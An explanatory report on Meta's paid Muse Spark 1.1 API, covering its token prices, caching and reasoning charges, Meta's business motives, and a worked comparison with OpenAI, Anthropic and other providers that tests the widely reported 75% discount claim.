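# The Price of Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 API Compared with OpenAI and Anthropic

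## What Meta began selling in July 2026

Muse Spark 1.1 is an artificial intelligence (AI) model from Meta, the company that owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. On July 9, 2026, Meta began charging software developers to use it, at $1.25 per million tokens they send to the model and $4.25 per million tokens it produces. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said these prices were about a quarter of what OpenAI and Anthropic, the makers of ChatGPT and Claude, charge for comparable models, and journalists soon wrote of a 75% discount and an AI price war. The price per token is only one part of a buyer's final bill, so the actual saving may differ.

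### The model and the service

Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1* (2026) presents a "multimodal reasoning model built for agentic tasks". Multimodal means the model takes in images, video and documents as well as text. A reasoning model works through a problem in writing before answering. Agentic tasks are multi-step jobs that a model does with software tools and little supervision, such as finding a bug in a program, fixing it and rerunning the tests.

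Muse Spark 1.1 comes from Meta Superintelligence Labs, the division under Alexandr Wang that Meta formed in 2025. The first Muse Spark was released in April 2026 to power Meta's own AI assistant, and only selected partners could connect their software to it. Version 1.1 was the first Spark model with a public API, as the programmer Simon Willison noted on launch day in *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1* (Willison, 2026). He had used the model for a few days before launch and had already written a small command-line program for accessing it.

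Meta named its service the Meta Model API. An API, or application programming interface, lets one piece of software send requests to another. Varghese and Paul, reporting the launch for Reuters, compared it to a digital bridge. For example, a shop that wants its website to answer customers' questions can have its software send each question to Meta. The model runs on Meta's computers and returns an answer within a few seconds. The shop never holds a copy of the model, and it pays according to how much it sends and receives.

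This arrangement makes Muse Spark 1.1 a closed model. Training an AI model produces a very large set of numbers, called its weights, and anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. The owner of a closed model keeps the weights private, so users can reach the model only through services the owner permits. The owner of an open-weights model publishes them for others to download. When the first Muse Spark came out, Fortune (2026) reported that anyone could download Meta's earlier models free, run them on their own equipment and modify them. Open weights still come with a licence. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* for Llama, the earlier family, sets out terms on permitted uses and on crediting Meta, and states that Meta cannot see what people type into a copy they have downloaded.

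The owner of a closed model sets the price of access, but any company with suitable computers can sell access to an open-weight model at a price it chooses. On October 15, 2026, Meta released the weights of a model called Muse Spark Open. Within a day, *Muse Spark Open API Pricing & Speed* (2026), from the price tracker ModelIndex.ai, listed five other companies selling access to it. All five charged $1.25 and $4.25, the same as Meta's rates for Muse Spark 1.1, though the listing mentioned no requirement that they match.

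### Tokens and the price list

A million tokens is about 750,000 English words, or several long novels. Each company splits text into tokens differently, so the same document can yield different counts with different models. The list price is the published price per million tokens, before discounts and regardless of how many tokens a job needs.

Providers charge separately for input and output tokens because generating tokens occupies the computers for longer than reading the same number. A model can process all the tokens of a prompt together, but it produces its answer one token at a time, and each new token requires another pass through the model. Meta's output price is 3.4 times its input price.

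Cached input is a third category, for text that the model has recently processed. In a long conversation or coding job, the developer's software usually resends the instructions and the whole history with every request. The provider can store its work on the start of the prompt and reuse it for the next request. OpenAI takes up to 95% off the price of reused tokens, and Meta's cached rate is 88% below its ordinary input rate. The discount covers only text that matches the earlier prompt without a break from the beginning, so developers tend to put fixed material such as instructions first and anything that changes last.

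The full list for Muse Spark 1.1 appears in *Meta Sparks A Price War*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI:

| What Meta charges for | Price |
|---|---|
| Input tokens | $1.25 per million |
| Cached input tokens | $0.15 per million |
| Output tokens, including reasoning tokens | $4.25 per million |
| Web searches | $2.50 per 1,000 |

The search charge applies when a developer lets the model search the web, and it is added to the token charges, according to *Meta Muse Spark 1.1 pricing*, a guide by the software vendor eesel AI. The guide also reports no surcharge for very long prompts, though the model accepts up to 1,048,576 tokens at once, and says the rates were unchanged on October 6, 2026. Meta kept the same three standard token prices for newer versions, according to the price table in *Muse Spark 1.3*, its product page from September.

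Newcomers are most likely to overlook the charge for reasoning tokens, the working that the model writes before its answer. Meta bills these tokens at the output rate, and its developer guide, *Build with Muse Spark, now available on Meta Model API* (de Paola, Treacy and Walters, 2026), lists this among three things to know from day one. Developers can set how much the model reasons, from "minimal" to "xhigh", and the guide advises them to match the effort to the task. The usage figures returned with a reply include the number of reasoning tokens, so a buyer can see what share of the bill they account for.

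### One bill, worked three ways

Take a request in which a developer sends 100,000 tokens, perhaps several files from a program together with instructions, and the model produces 20,000 tokens of reasoning and answer combined. At the list price:

- Input: 100,000 ÷ 1,000,000 × $1.25 = $0.125
- Output: 20,000 ÷ 1,000,000 × $4.25 = $0.085
- Total: $0.21

Output makes up a sixth of the tokens here and about two fifths of the cost.

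If the developer sent most of the same material a moment earlier, so that 90,000 of the 100,000 input tokens come from the cache, those tokens cost 90,000 ÷ 1,000,000 × $0.15, or $0.0135. The other 10,000 cost $0.0125 at the full rate. This reduces the input cost from $0.125 to $0.026. Output still costs $0.085, so the total is $0.111, a little over half the original bill.

The third version uses uncached input again, but the problem is harder or the developer has turned the reasoning up, so the model writes 40,000 more reasoning tokens. The output, now 60,000 tokens, costs $0.255 and the input costs $0.125, for a total of $0.38. The developer pays 81% more than without the extra reasoning, for the same prompt and an answer of the same length.

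The list price was the same in all three cases, but the bills ranged from 11 to 38 cents. Web searches would add little, since ten searches cost 2.5 cents.

Caching matters more in agentic work, where a single job involves many requests. On a sample project with five planted bugs, de Paola and colleagues report that the model fixed all five and took 7.6 turns on average. Suppose a larger job takes eight turns and the software sends the same 100,000 tokens each time. Without a cache, the input costs eight times 12.5 cents, or $1.00. If the first turn is billed at the full rate and the other seven at the cached rate of 1.5 cents, the input costs 23 cents. Actual savings would be smaller, because a real history grows from turn to turn and some requests miss the cache. A comparison of input prices that leaves out the cached rate can still be far off for this kind of work.

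### Terms of the preview

Meta released the service as a public preview, which let outsiders use it before the company considered it finished. Weiss (2026) reported in Fortune that Meta did not say when a full release would follow. At first the preview was open only to developers in the United States. Each new account came with $20 of free credit, after which developers paid for what they used, with no subscription. The credit covers about 95 requests like the first one above, at 21 cents each.

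Reports differ on how easily developers could get access. De Paola and colleagues call the service "self-serve" and tell readers to sign up and create a key, the secret code that identifies a paying account, without mentioning a waitlist. Varghese and Paul wrote that developers in the United States "can now access" the model. But Quartz reported the same day that Meta had admitted some early partners and that others could ask to join through a waitlist. *Meta Sparks A Price War* also lists a waitlist. It came out at least two weeks after the launch, since it refers to a Google release from later in July.

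The two descriptions can both be true. "Self-serve" often means only that a customer can sign up without talking to a salesperson, and the customer may still have to wait for the account to become active. Meta's guide is dated July 8, but the company could have revised it once access became easier. Any developer in the United States could very likely apply on the first day, but it is unclear how many could start work that day.

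Meta also kept the model off outside marketplaces at first. Quartz reported that Muse Spark 1.1 would not be available for the time being on OpenRouter, a service that lets developers use many companies' models with one account. Both restrictions had loosened by September. *Your next build starts with Muse*, the front page of Meta's developer site, then advertised "expanded global access" and listed OpenRouter as one way to use Muse Spark. The page still included the words "public preview".

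Meta's standard prices for Muse Spark 1.1, $1.25 and $4.25, include a promise not to train its models on what customers send or on the replies they receive, according to *Models*, a page of Meta's technical documentation. Meta later added a much cheaper contributor tier for developers who allow such training, but only for newer versions of the model.

### Switching from OpenAI or Anthropic

A low price attracts customers only if switching suppliers costs less than it saves. Most developers who might buy from Meta had already written software around OpenAI's or Anthropic's API. Each company has its own request format, a fixed way of laying out the instructions, the conversation so far and the settings. Each also supplies a software development kit (SDK), a library of ready-made code that puts requests into that format. A supplier with its own format would have required these developers to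 rewrite and retest their software.

Meta built its service to accept the formats that developers already used. A developer can switch a program from OpenAI to Muse Spark by replacing the service's internet address, the key and the model name. The rest of the code can stay as it is, and de Paola and colleagues call the move a "two-line change". Wang told the journalist Alex Heath in an interview about the launch that this was deliberate, and that Meta wanted adoption to be easy for developers starting out. According to *Meta Launches Muse Spark 1.1*, in the trade publication eWeek, the compatibility also helps teams that only want to compare models, since they can run the same tests on Meta's model with little setup.

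It is less certain whether Anthropic's customers had the same convenience on the first day. *Why Meta is selling AI models now* (Heath, 2026), published on July 10, reports that compatibility with the Claude SDK "isn't part of this release", although Wang did not rule it out. However, Meta's guide, dated July 8, describes this compatibility, through Anthropic's Messages format. By July 27, Meta's general documentation listed the Anthropic SDK and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, as tools that work with the service, and gave the same price per token whichever format a developer chooses. Outside Meta, *Meta Model API*, by LiteLLM, which makes software for connecting programs to many different models, also describes the service as accepting Anthropic's format without translation.

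The compatibility was available within three weeks of the launch. Meta may have finished it shortly after Wang spoke and updated the guide, or Wang may have meant something narrower, such as official support for Anthropic's own library. Either way, a developer who read the interview and ruled out Meta for lacking compatibility would have been wrong by the end of the month.

A compatible format removes the work of connecting to a new model, but switching takes other work too. Modular's *Anthropic-compatible API*, a handbook entry from an AI infrastructure company, defines the term by the interface, the format of requests and replies, and the way a program proves its identity. The definition doesn't cover how well the model does the job. Prompts that a team has tuned to Claude over several months may get poorer results from Muse Spark, so the team has to test them. There are also technical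 differences. Meta's recommended configuration for one popular coding tool includes a setting that carries the model's reasoning over from one turn to the next. Without it, the model starts its reasoning over each turn and can lose track of a long job, and the developer pays for the repeated reasoning at the output rate.

Easy switching also works against Meta, because a customer who arrived by changing two lines of code can leave by changing them back. OpenRouter makes moving between suppliers even easier. Meta therefore had little prospect of attracting developers with a low price and keeping them after raising it, unless it gave them another reason to stay.

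## What was new about Meta charging for a model

Meta had offered AI models to outside developers since 2023 and had given them away for most of that time, so its decision to charge for Muse Spark 1.1 was news in itself. AInauten's *Zuckerberg on Meta's AI Push*, a digest of an interview that Zuckerberg gave Bloomberg, calls it Meta's "first paid AI coding model". That appears to be right if "paid" means that developers pay Meta directly for the tokens they use. But Meta was already earning money from Llama, its earlier family of models, because some of the companies that ran Llama paid it a share of their revenue.

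### Four ways to supply a model

Meta has published model weights, licensed them, taken a share of what other companies earn by running its models, and sold access to a model it runs itself.

| Arrangement | Who runs the model | Who pays Meta | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing weights | Anyone who downloads them | Nobody | Llama, from 2023 |
| Licensing | Anyone the licence covers | Nobody, under Llama's standard licence | Llama's terms of use |
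| Revenue sharing | A hosting company, such as a cloud provider | The host, out of what its customers pay | Llama hosting deals, made public in 2025 |
| Metered access | Meta | The developer, per token | Muse Spark 1.1, from July 2026 |

Most Llama users paid no licence fee. Starting with Llama 2, released in July 2023, only companies whose products already had more than 700 million monthly users had to negotiate separate terms. Zuckerberg told analysts that month that cloud companies reselling Llama should also give Meta part of the proceeds, though he did not expect this to bring in much soon.

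Revenue sharing and metered access differ in who sets the price. Under revenue sharing, a host pays for the computers, sets the price and bills the customer. Meta gets a cut but cannot decide to undercut OpenAI. With metered access, Meta runs the model itself, bears the cost of every request and chooses what to charge. It therefore could not have offered a price like the one it announced in July 2026 through its Llama hosts.

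### What Meta earned from Llama

In July 2024 Zuckerberg wrote in a blog post that "selling access" to AI models was not Meta's business model. He was arguing for open weights. A company that depends on selling access loses customers when it gives its model away, but Meta made its money from advertising and had little to lose.

Eight months later, a court filing complicated this. It came from Kadrey v. Meta, in which authors accuse the company of training Llama on pirated e-books. According to *Meta has revenue sharing agreements with Llama AI model hosts, filing reveals* (2025), a TechCrunch story, the authors' attorneys wrote that Meta "shares a percentage of the revenue" that hosts earn from people using Llama. The Daily Star's *Meta's Llama AI generates revenue through cloud hosting deals, lawsuit reveals* dates the disclosure to March 19, 2025, and lists eight hosting partners that Meta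 had named, including Microsoft's Azure, Google Cloud and Amazon's AWS. The filing does not identify which hosts paid Meta, so some of the eight may not have.

The attorneys had an interest in showing that Meta profited from Llama, but the deals they described are the kind Zuckerberg had told analysts he wanted, so their existence is hard to doubt. Their size is unclear because neither report gives an amount. Zuckerberg's blog post is also consistent with the filing, because a company can collect some money from hosts without building its business on it.

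Meta had also run models for outside developers before. In April 2025, at a conference for Llama developers, it announced the Llama API, which let developers send requests to Llama models on Meta's computers. Access was limited and free, and Meta announced no prices. The service that opened in July 2026 had the same basic form, but Meta charged for it and offered a model that developers could not get anywhere else.

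### From a closed model to a paid one

The Llama API arrived in the same month as Llama 4. *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* (Kahn, 2026) describes Llama 4 as "widely panned as a dud". Meta then rebuilt its AI organisation around Wang and released no major model for a year. It unveiled the first Muse Spark on April 8, 2026, and kept the weights private. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) calls this a pivot from the company's earlier open-source strategy.

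Kahn points out that limiting the API to selected partners in a private preview made Muse Spark even more proprietary than the models of Meta's rivals, which any developer could pay to use. Neither Kahn nor *Life After Llama*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, mentions a price for the preview. If some partners paid, Meta's first metered sales came a few months before July, and the July launch extended them to developers in general.

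Developers outside that group waited longer than Meta had led them to expect. Creative Collaboration's *Meta keeps delaying the Muse Spark API developers were promised* (2026), published on June 4, describes repeated delays and a new promise that the API would arrive in June. The API opened on July 9.

The first Muse Spark would probably have been hard to sell to programmers anyway. *Life After Llama* reports that it scored 47 on a coding index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 57. Meta acknowledged weaknesses in coding and in long agentic jobs. Zuckerberg later called coding the first real market for agents and presented version 1.1 as a strong model for that work. This order of events is consistent with Meta holding back the paid API until it had a better coding model, though Meta has not said that it did.

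On Meta's second-quarter earnings call on July 29, Zuckerberg explained why Meta had closed the model. He said a model for Meta's own products can be uneven, while one released for everybody to use has to be more well-rounded, which takes extra work. He wanted the new lab to be free to build the most intelligent models it could. He has not said that Meta closed the model in order to charge for it, but closing it gave Meta control of the price.

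By 2026, Zuckerberg expected Meta to both release open-source models and sell API access. In his 2024 blog post, he had argued that Meta could afford to give models away because it did not sell access to them. In April 2026, he promised that the Muse family would include new open-source models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026). In July, he told analysts that such releases would not take away from the API business, because somebody still has to run the models and owning the computing power to do so efficiently is an advantage. Meta followed this plan in October when it released Muse Spark Open.

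He also told analysts that many companies do not want to rely on a small number of closed labs. That is a good argument for open weights, but it also counts against Meta's paid service, because a business that builds on Muse Spark 1.1 cannot run the model elsewhere if Meta raises the price or withdraws it.

### Why Meta wanted to sell access

Wang gave the simplest reason, which was the size of the market. He told Heath that Meta saw the API as a real business and not only as a way to learn. He said demand for tokens was "gigantic and growing very, very quickly", and that even a slice of it could be "a very meaningful business even for Meta at our scale".

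It would have to be a large slice to make up even 1% of Meta's revenue, which was $64.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At 21 cents a request, as in the first worked bill above, Meta would need about 3.1 billion requests in a quarter, or 33 million a day, to bring in $646 million. Its advertising brings in that much in less than a day. Wang's claim is plausible if coding agents spread as fast as the industry expects, since a single agent can send hundreds of requests in an afternoon. But Wang was forecasting the market before Meta had any sales figures of its own.

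Zuckerberg's reasons had more to do with Meta's data centres. The company spent $31.1 billion on capital projects in the second quarter of 2026, mostly servers, data centres and networks. He told analysts that other companies were offering to rent its computing capacity for well above what Meta had paid. Meta could accept, but he expected "a significantly higher margin on selling intelligence rather than selling compute directly". When Meta sells the output of its own model, it can earn money from the model as well as from the server that runs it. Fortune lists the API among several businesses meant to earn this higher margin, along with better advertising, agents that answer customers' messages and a personal assistant.

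In October he added an argument from fixed costs, according to Eastmoney's *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事！Meta财报会* (2026), an abridged, AI-assisted Chinese translation of the third-quarter call. Training a model is expensive however many people use it, so once Meta has paid for a leading model, he argued, it should take on as much high-margin work for it as it can. He gave the API as one example. This reasoning is standard for software and other products that are expensive to develop, because the maker gains from any extra sale that brings in more than it costs to supply.

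The comparison with software is imperfect because each additional request takes up computing capacity. Susan Li, the chief financial officer, said in July that Meta was short of capacity and had profitable uses for more of it in its existing business. A processor serving an API customer cannot rank Instagram videos or choose advertisements at the same time. The API makes sense for Meta only if it earns more from that capacity than those other uses would, or if Meta values a foothold in the market enough to accept less for a while. Li's case for the API was partly that having several ways to earn money from its computers would make construction easier to fund, and Meta would still have the capacity when it needed it.

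Meta was also paying other companies to use their models. Li named "third-party AI token costs" among the main reasons Meta's spending had risen in the second quarter. Zuckerberg told analysts that Meta was building coding and productivity tools partly because its own staff needed them, and that it now saw an opportunity to sell them. Meta therefore had a reason to develop a good coding model even if few outsiders paid for it.

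None of this requires a low price. Zuckerberg justified one on principle, telling analysts that Meta had always tried to make its products affordable for everyone. Weiss reported that he had announced the model with a promise of "aggressive pricing". Charging less also makes commercial sense for a late entrant, since developers who are satisfied with Claude or ChatGPT need a reason to try a third supplier.

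### How the three companies earn their money

Meta still earns nearly all its revenue from advertising. The second-quarter figures below come from its earnings call, and the third-quarter figures come from Eastmoney's translation and Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026).

| Meta's revenue in 2026, in billions of dollars | April–June | July–September |
|---|---|---|
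| Advertising | 59.4 | 63.1 |
| Other revenue from its apps | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Reality Labs (smart glasses and headsets) | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Total | 60.8 | 64.6 |

Advertising made up almost 98% of the total in both quarters. Most of the other app revenue came from subscriptions and from businesses that pay to send messages on WhatsApp. AI also contributes to advertising revenue, because Meta uses language models to choose which advertisements people see. Meta credited improvements of this kind with a 15.7% increase in conversions on Facebook, meaning purchases and other actions that advertisers pay to encourage. Meta was therefore earning money from AI on a large scale before it began charging for a model, but that money came from advertisers paying for customers.

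OpenAI and Anthropic have no advertising business comparable in size to Meta's. They earn most of their revenue by selling access to their models, through subscriptions to ChatGPT and Claude and through their APIs. OpenAI has relied more on subscriptions, and Anthropic more on businesses that use its models through the API.

If Anthropic lowered its API prices by three quarters, it would collect a quarter as much from its existing customers until their usage grew. Meta had no paying API customers yet in July 2026, so its low price did not reduce any existing revenue.

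### API sales since July

Meta does not appear to have published any figure for API revenue. Its second-quarter results could not include the paid service, because the quarter ended on June 30, nine days before the launch. On the July call Li said only that Meta was "encouraged by the initial results". The third quarter was the first with paid sales, but neither Xinhua's report nor Eastmoney's summary of the call gives an API figure.

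Meta's published accounts allow a rough estimate of its API sales. Meta has not said where it records them, but the natural place is the line for other revenue from its apps. That line grew by about $100 million between the second quarter and the third. WhatsApp messaging and subscriptions were also growing, and Meta named them as the main source of the line's growth over the year. API sales in the twelve weeks from July 9 to September 30 were therefore probably well below $100 million, or less than 0.2% of Meta's revenue. The estimate would be wrong if Meta records the sales elsewhere or if another part of the line shrank.

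There is also little evidence of how much customers use the model. Meta's developer blog quotes praise from business customers, including Amjad Masad, the chief executive of the coding company Replit, who calls Muse Spark "a complete agentic foundation". Meta chose which endorsements to print, and they show that known companies tried the model but not how much any of them bought.

Several larger numbers don't measure API adoption but are easily mistaken for it. The best known is for Muse, a consumer personal agent that Meta launched in August 2026 and that shares its name with the model family. Veiga (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*, that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts by October. According to Eastmoney, about a quarter of them use it on any given day, most often for shopping. Most people use Muse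 for free, and Meta plans to earn money from it through subscriptions and commissions on purchases. These users are not developers and do not pay by the token. Meta pays the computing cost of their requests, which Zuckerberg described as very high for now.

Zuckerberg said a million businesses were using Meta's business agents each week, but they are also a separate group. The agents answer customers on WhatsApp and Messenger, and a shop can use one without writing any software.

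Meta's hiring suggests that it wants to sell much more than it does now. In July Zuckerberg admitted that serving business customers beyond advertisers was "somewhat of a new muscle" for the company. On September 28 Meta announced a new unit, Meta Enterprise Platform, to sell the Muse models and its other AI tools to businesses, and recruited CJ Desai to run it. Desai was then chief executive of the database company MongoDB, whose shares fell by as much as 27% on the news (Dina, 2026, *"Next major pillar": Zuckerberg launches Meta Enterprise Platform*). Zuckerberg said on a call in October that the unit's growth was hard to predict. Eastmoney's summary of the call suggests that Meta's AI businesses may begin to add revenue in 2027 and take longer to reach large-scale sales.

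## Where the figure of 75 percent comes from

Zuckerberg gave the figure to Bloomberg in an interview before the launch. Quartz, citing Bloomberg, reported on July 9 that he put Meta's price at roughly 25% of what Anthropic and OpenAI charge "for comparable models". By the next day, some coverage was reporting that Meta's price was 75% below its rivals' prices in general. That week's price lists support the claim about comparable models fairly well, but not the broader one.

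### From a quarter to 75% cheaper

*Meta加入AI价格战* ("Meta joins the AI price war"), by 杨 for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, gives the most detailed account of the interview. According to the article, Zuckerberg compared Meta's price with the official prices of top models of the same class from OpenAI and Anthropic. The Information also understood Bloomberg's report as a comparison with the advertised prices of top models.

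None of these accounts quotes Zuckerberg's exact words for the figure or names the models he had in mind. Meta's launch benchmark chart compared Muse Spark 1.1 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 API pricing squeezes OpenAI and Anthropic*. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both cost $5 per million input tokens, and Meta's $1.25 is exactly a quarter of that, so Zuckerberg was most likely comparing input prices with these two models. The discount was larger on output tokens, for which Meta charged about a sixth of Anthropic's rate and a seventh of OpenAI's.

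Press coverage quickly dropped the qualifiers. The headline of 杨's article already shortens the comparison to a quarter of Anthropic's price, which a reader could take to mean everything Anthropic sells. In *Meta thinks its newer, cheaper AI is the best way to beat...*, published by Android Authority on July 10, Bonggolto (2026) wrote that Meta would charge about 25% of what "the top AI providers" do. The line under the headline went further, saying that Meta "undercuts rivals by a massive 75 percent". The headline also added Google's Gemini, although Zuckerberg's comparison was with OpenAI and Anthropic.

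A quarter of the price is a 75% discount, so the arithmetic is correct. Changing "comparable models" to "rivals" is the problem, because OpenAI and Anthropic each sell several models at very different prices, and some of the cheaper ones cost about as much as Meta's. The percentage also sounds more exact than "about a quarter", which seems to be how Zuckerberg put it.

### List prices on launch day

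Sellers update their price pages, so a page read in December may not show what a customer paid in July. Anthropic's dated price lists cover July. Its *Claude Model Pricing* (2026), in force from May 27, lists Opus 4.8 at $5 for input and $25 for output, and the August 31 edition has the same prices. Anthropic also sold a more expensive model, Claude Fable 5, at $10 and $50. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reported those prices when the model launched in June, and they were unchanged in the August list.

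OpenAI's newest model family, GPT-5.6, became generally available on the same day as Muse Spark 1.1 and comes in three sizes, Sol, Terra and Luna. Willison quotes the prices from OpenAI's announcement. In *GPT 5.6 release*, ndurner notes that Sol, the largest, kept the token prices of GPT-5.5. The release therefore did not affect Zuckerberg's comparison. A table in the OpenAI developer forum post *Sol now costs over 20% less* gives the same launch prices, along with the cached rates. It also shows that OpenAI cut the price of Luna by 80% on July 30, so the prices below should not be read as current.

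Two models from other companies show the range of prices on the market. Elon Musk's SpaceXAI released Grok 4.5 on July 8, and AWS sells it for $2 and $6, according to its listing, *Grok 4.5*. The Chinese company Z.ai charged $1.40 and $4.40 for GLM-5.2, according to Puter's *Z.ai GLM API Pricing* (2026). Cloudflare, which also hosts GLM-5.2, lists the same prices.

| Model | Input | Cached input | Output |
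|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 | $1.25 | $0.15 | $4.25 |
| Claude Fable 5 | $10.00 | $1.00 | $50.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $5.00 | $0.50 | $25.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, introductory price | $2.00 | $0.20 | $10.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, planned standard price | $3.00 | $0.30 | $15.00 |
| GPT-5.5 | $5.00 | $0.50 | $30.00 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $5.00 | $0.50 | $30.00 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | $2.50 | $0.25 | $15.00 |
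| GPT-5.6 Luna | $1.00 | $0.10 | $6.00 |
| Grok 4.5 | $2.00 | $0.30 | $6.00 |
| GLM-5.2 | $1.40 | $0.26 | $4.40 |

All prices are per million tokens. The cached rate for Grok 4.5 comes from *Grok 4.5 API Pricing Calculator* (2026), which checked it on July 24. The cached rate for GLM-5.2 is Cloudflare's.

Sonnet 5, Anthropic's mid-priced model, needs two rows because Anthropic launched it in June at a temporary discount. The price was to rise from $2 and $10 to $3 and $15 on September 1, so a buyer planning ahead in July had reason to use the higher figures. Anthropic later made the lower price permanent, according to a note dated August 10 in its *Claude Sonnet 5*.

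### The discount against each model

Meta's discount is one minus its price divided by the rival's price. Compared with Opus 4.8, the discount is 75% on input (1 − 1.25 ÷ 5) and 83% on output (1 − 4.25 ÷ 25). The table below lists the discounts compared with the other models and the cost of the earlier example request on each model. That request, with 100,000 input tokens and 20,000 output tokens, costs 21 cents on Muse Spark 1.1.

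| Compared with | Discount on input | Discount on output | Rival's bill for the request | Discount on the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 88% | 92% | $2.00 | 90% |
| GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 Sol | 75% | 86% | $1.10 | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 75% | 83% | $1.00 | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 at $3 and $15 | 58% | 72% | $0.60 | 65% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 50% | 72% | $0.55 | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 at $2 and $10 | 38% | 58% | $0.40 | 48% |
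| Grok 4.5 | 38% | 29% | $0.32 | 34% |
| GLM-5.2 | 11% | 3% | $0.23 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Meta costs 25% more | 29% | $0.22 | 5% |

The 75% figure exactly matches Meta's discount on input compared with Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It is slightly too low for a whole request, because Meta's discount on output is larger. It is well below the discount compared with Fable 5, which costs almost ten times as much as Muse Spark 1.1 for the same token counts.

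Meta's saving is less than 75% against every other model in the table. Sonnet 5 is the most important of these because Anthropic describes its performance as close to that of Opus 4.8. The request that costs $1.00 on Opus costs 40 cents on Sonnet 5 and 21 cents on Muse Spark 1.1. Most of the saving that the headlines credited to Meta was therefore already available from Anthropic, at least for work that Sonnet 5 could do well enough.

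Some small models from the same two companies had lower input prices than Meta's model. Luna and Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's cheapest current model, both cost $1 per million input tokens. Haiku's output price was $5 per million, so the request would cost 20 cents, a cent less than with Muse Spark 1.1. Meta's price can be a new floor among major American providers, as The Decoder called it, only if small models are left out.

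*Meta Sparks A Price War* rates Muse Spark 1.1 as strong on tool use but "roughly second-tier" in overall intelligence, so the most expensive models may not be its closest equivalents. For a buyer whose work Luna or GLM-5.2 could do equally well, the discount on this request would be only 5% or 8%.

Meta was also not the first to undercut Opus 4.8 by this much. The day before, Musk had presented Grok 4.5 as "an Opus-class model" at lower cost, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. Grok 4.5 cost 60% less than Opus on input and 76% less on output.

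### How the mix of tokens changes the discount

The discount on a whole bill is the average of the input and output discounts, weighted by how much of the rival's bill goes to each. On Opus 4.8, the request costs 50 cents for input and 50 cents for output, so the two discounts count equally and the overall discount is 79%, halfway between 75% and 83%.

Other jobs use different proportions of input and output. Condensing a long contract into a short summary uses mostly input, while drafting a long report from brief instructions uses mostly output. The table includes both jobs, along with the earlier request and its version with heavier reasoning.

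| Input and output tokens | Against Opus 4.8 | Against Sonnet 5 at $2 and $10 | Against GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 and 2,000 (summary of a long document) | 76% less | 39% less | 19% more |
| 100,000 and 20,000 (the earlier request) | 79% less | 48% less | 5% less |
| 100,000 and 60,000 (with heavier reasoning) | 81% less | 53% less | 17% less |
| 2,000 and 20,000 (long report from a short prompt) | 83% less | 57% less | 28% less |

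Meta's discount against Opus 4.8 is between 75% and 83%, whatever the mix of input and output tokens. The range is wider against Sonnet 5. Whether Meta's model is cheaper than Luna depends on the mix. Meta charges 25 cents more per million input tokens and $1.75 less per million output tokens, so the two cost the same when a job uses seven input tokens for every output token. Luna is cheaper for jobs with a smaller share of output.

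These figures assume that each model uses the same number of tokens, but models can split identical text into different numbers of tokens. Willison points out that Sonnet 5 turns the same input into about 30% more tokens than Sonnet 4.6 did. At the same price per token, a prompt that cost $1.00 on the older model would cost about $1.30 on the newer one. Models also differ in how much text they generate to finish a task, which can change the real saving much more than the choice of prompt does.

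### What list prices leave out

Standard input and output rates leave out other charges, and the most important of these for coding agents is the price of cached tokens. In July, Anthropic and OpenAI charged 50 cents per million cached tokens on Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, a tenth of their normal input rate. Meta charged 15 cents, which is 70% less. Repeated input therefore brings Meta's overall discount below 75%.

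Anthropic charges for storing text in the cache as well as for reading it back, and so does OpenAI from GPT-5.6 onwards. Anthropic's *Pricing* documentation lists the storage charge as 1.25 times the normal input rate for five minutes and twice the normal rate for an hour. Meta's price list has no separate storage charge.

Take the eight-turn job from earlier, in which the software sends the same 100,000 tokens each time. The input costs 23 cents on Muse Spark 1.1. On Opus 4.8 with five-minute storage, the first turn costs 62.5 cents and the other seven cost 5 cents each:

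- Opus 4.8: $0.625 + 7 × $0.05 = $0.975
- Meta's discount: 1 − 0.23 ÷ 0.975 = 76%

The two effects nearly cancel out here. One-hour storage, which suits a person who stops to read between turns, raises the Opus bill to $1.35 and the discount to 83%. GPT-5.5 has no storage charge, and its input costs 85 cents, which makes the discount 73%. In a much longer job, the storage charge matters less and the discount on input moves towards 70%.

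Batch processing narrows the gap further. Anthropic charges half price for both input and output when a customer submits many requests at once and can wait for the answers, for example to sort a year of support emails overnight. The request then costs 50 cents on Opus 4.8, and Meta's discount shrinks from 79% to 58%. On Sonnet 5 it costs 20 cents, slightly less than Meta charges. Meta's published price table lists no batch rate, so a company with a lot of work that isn't urgent might save nothing by switching from Sonnet.

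Meta's discount tends to be larger on long prompts. The pricing calculator for Grok 4.5 shows the input and output rates doubling once a prompt reaches 200,000 tokens. A request with 300,000 input tokens and 20,000 output tokens would cost $1.44 on Grok and 46 cents on Muse Spark 1.1, a discount of 68%, compared with 36% without the surcharge. OpenAI's *Flagship models*, a price table from late August, also lists higher rates for long prompts, with the input rate doubled and the output rate raised by half. If the same increases had applied to Sol's July prices, Meta's discounts on a long prompt would have been 88% on input and 91% on output. Anthropic has no long-prompt surcharge on its recent models, so the comparison with Opus 4.8 doesn't change with prompt length.

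Anthropic also adds 10% when customers require processing in the United States, which raises the bill on Opus 4.8 from $1.00 to $1.10. It charges $10 per 1,000 web searches, while Meta charges $2.50, which happens to be 75% less.

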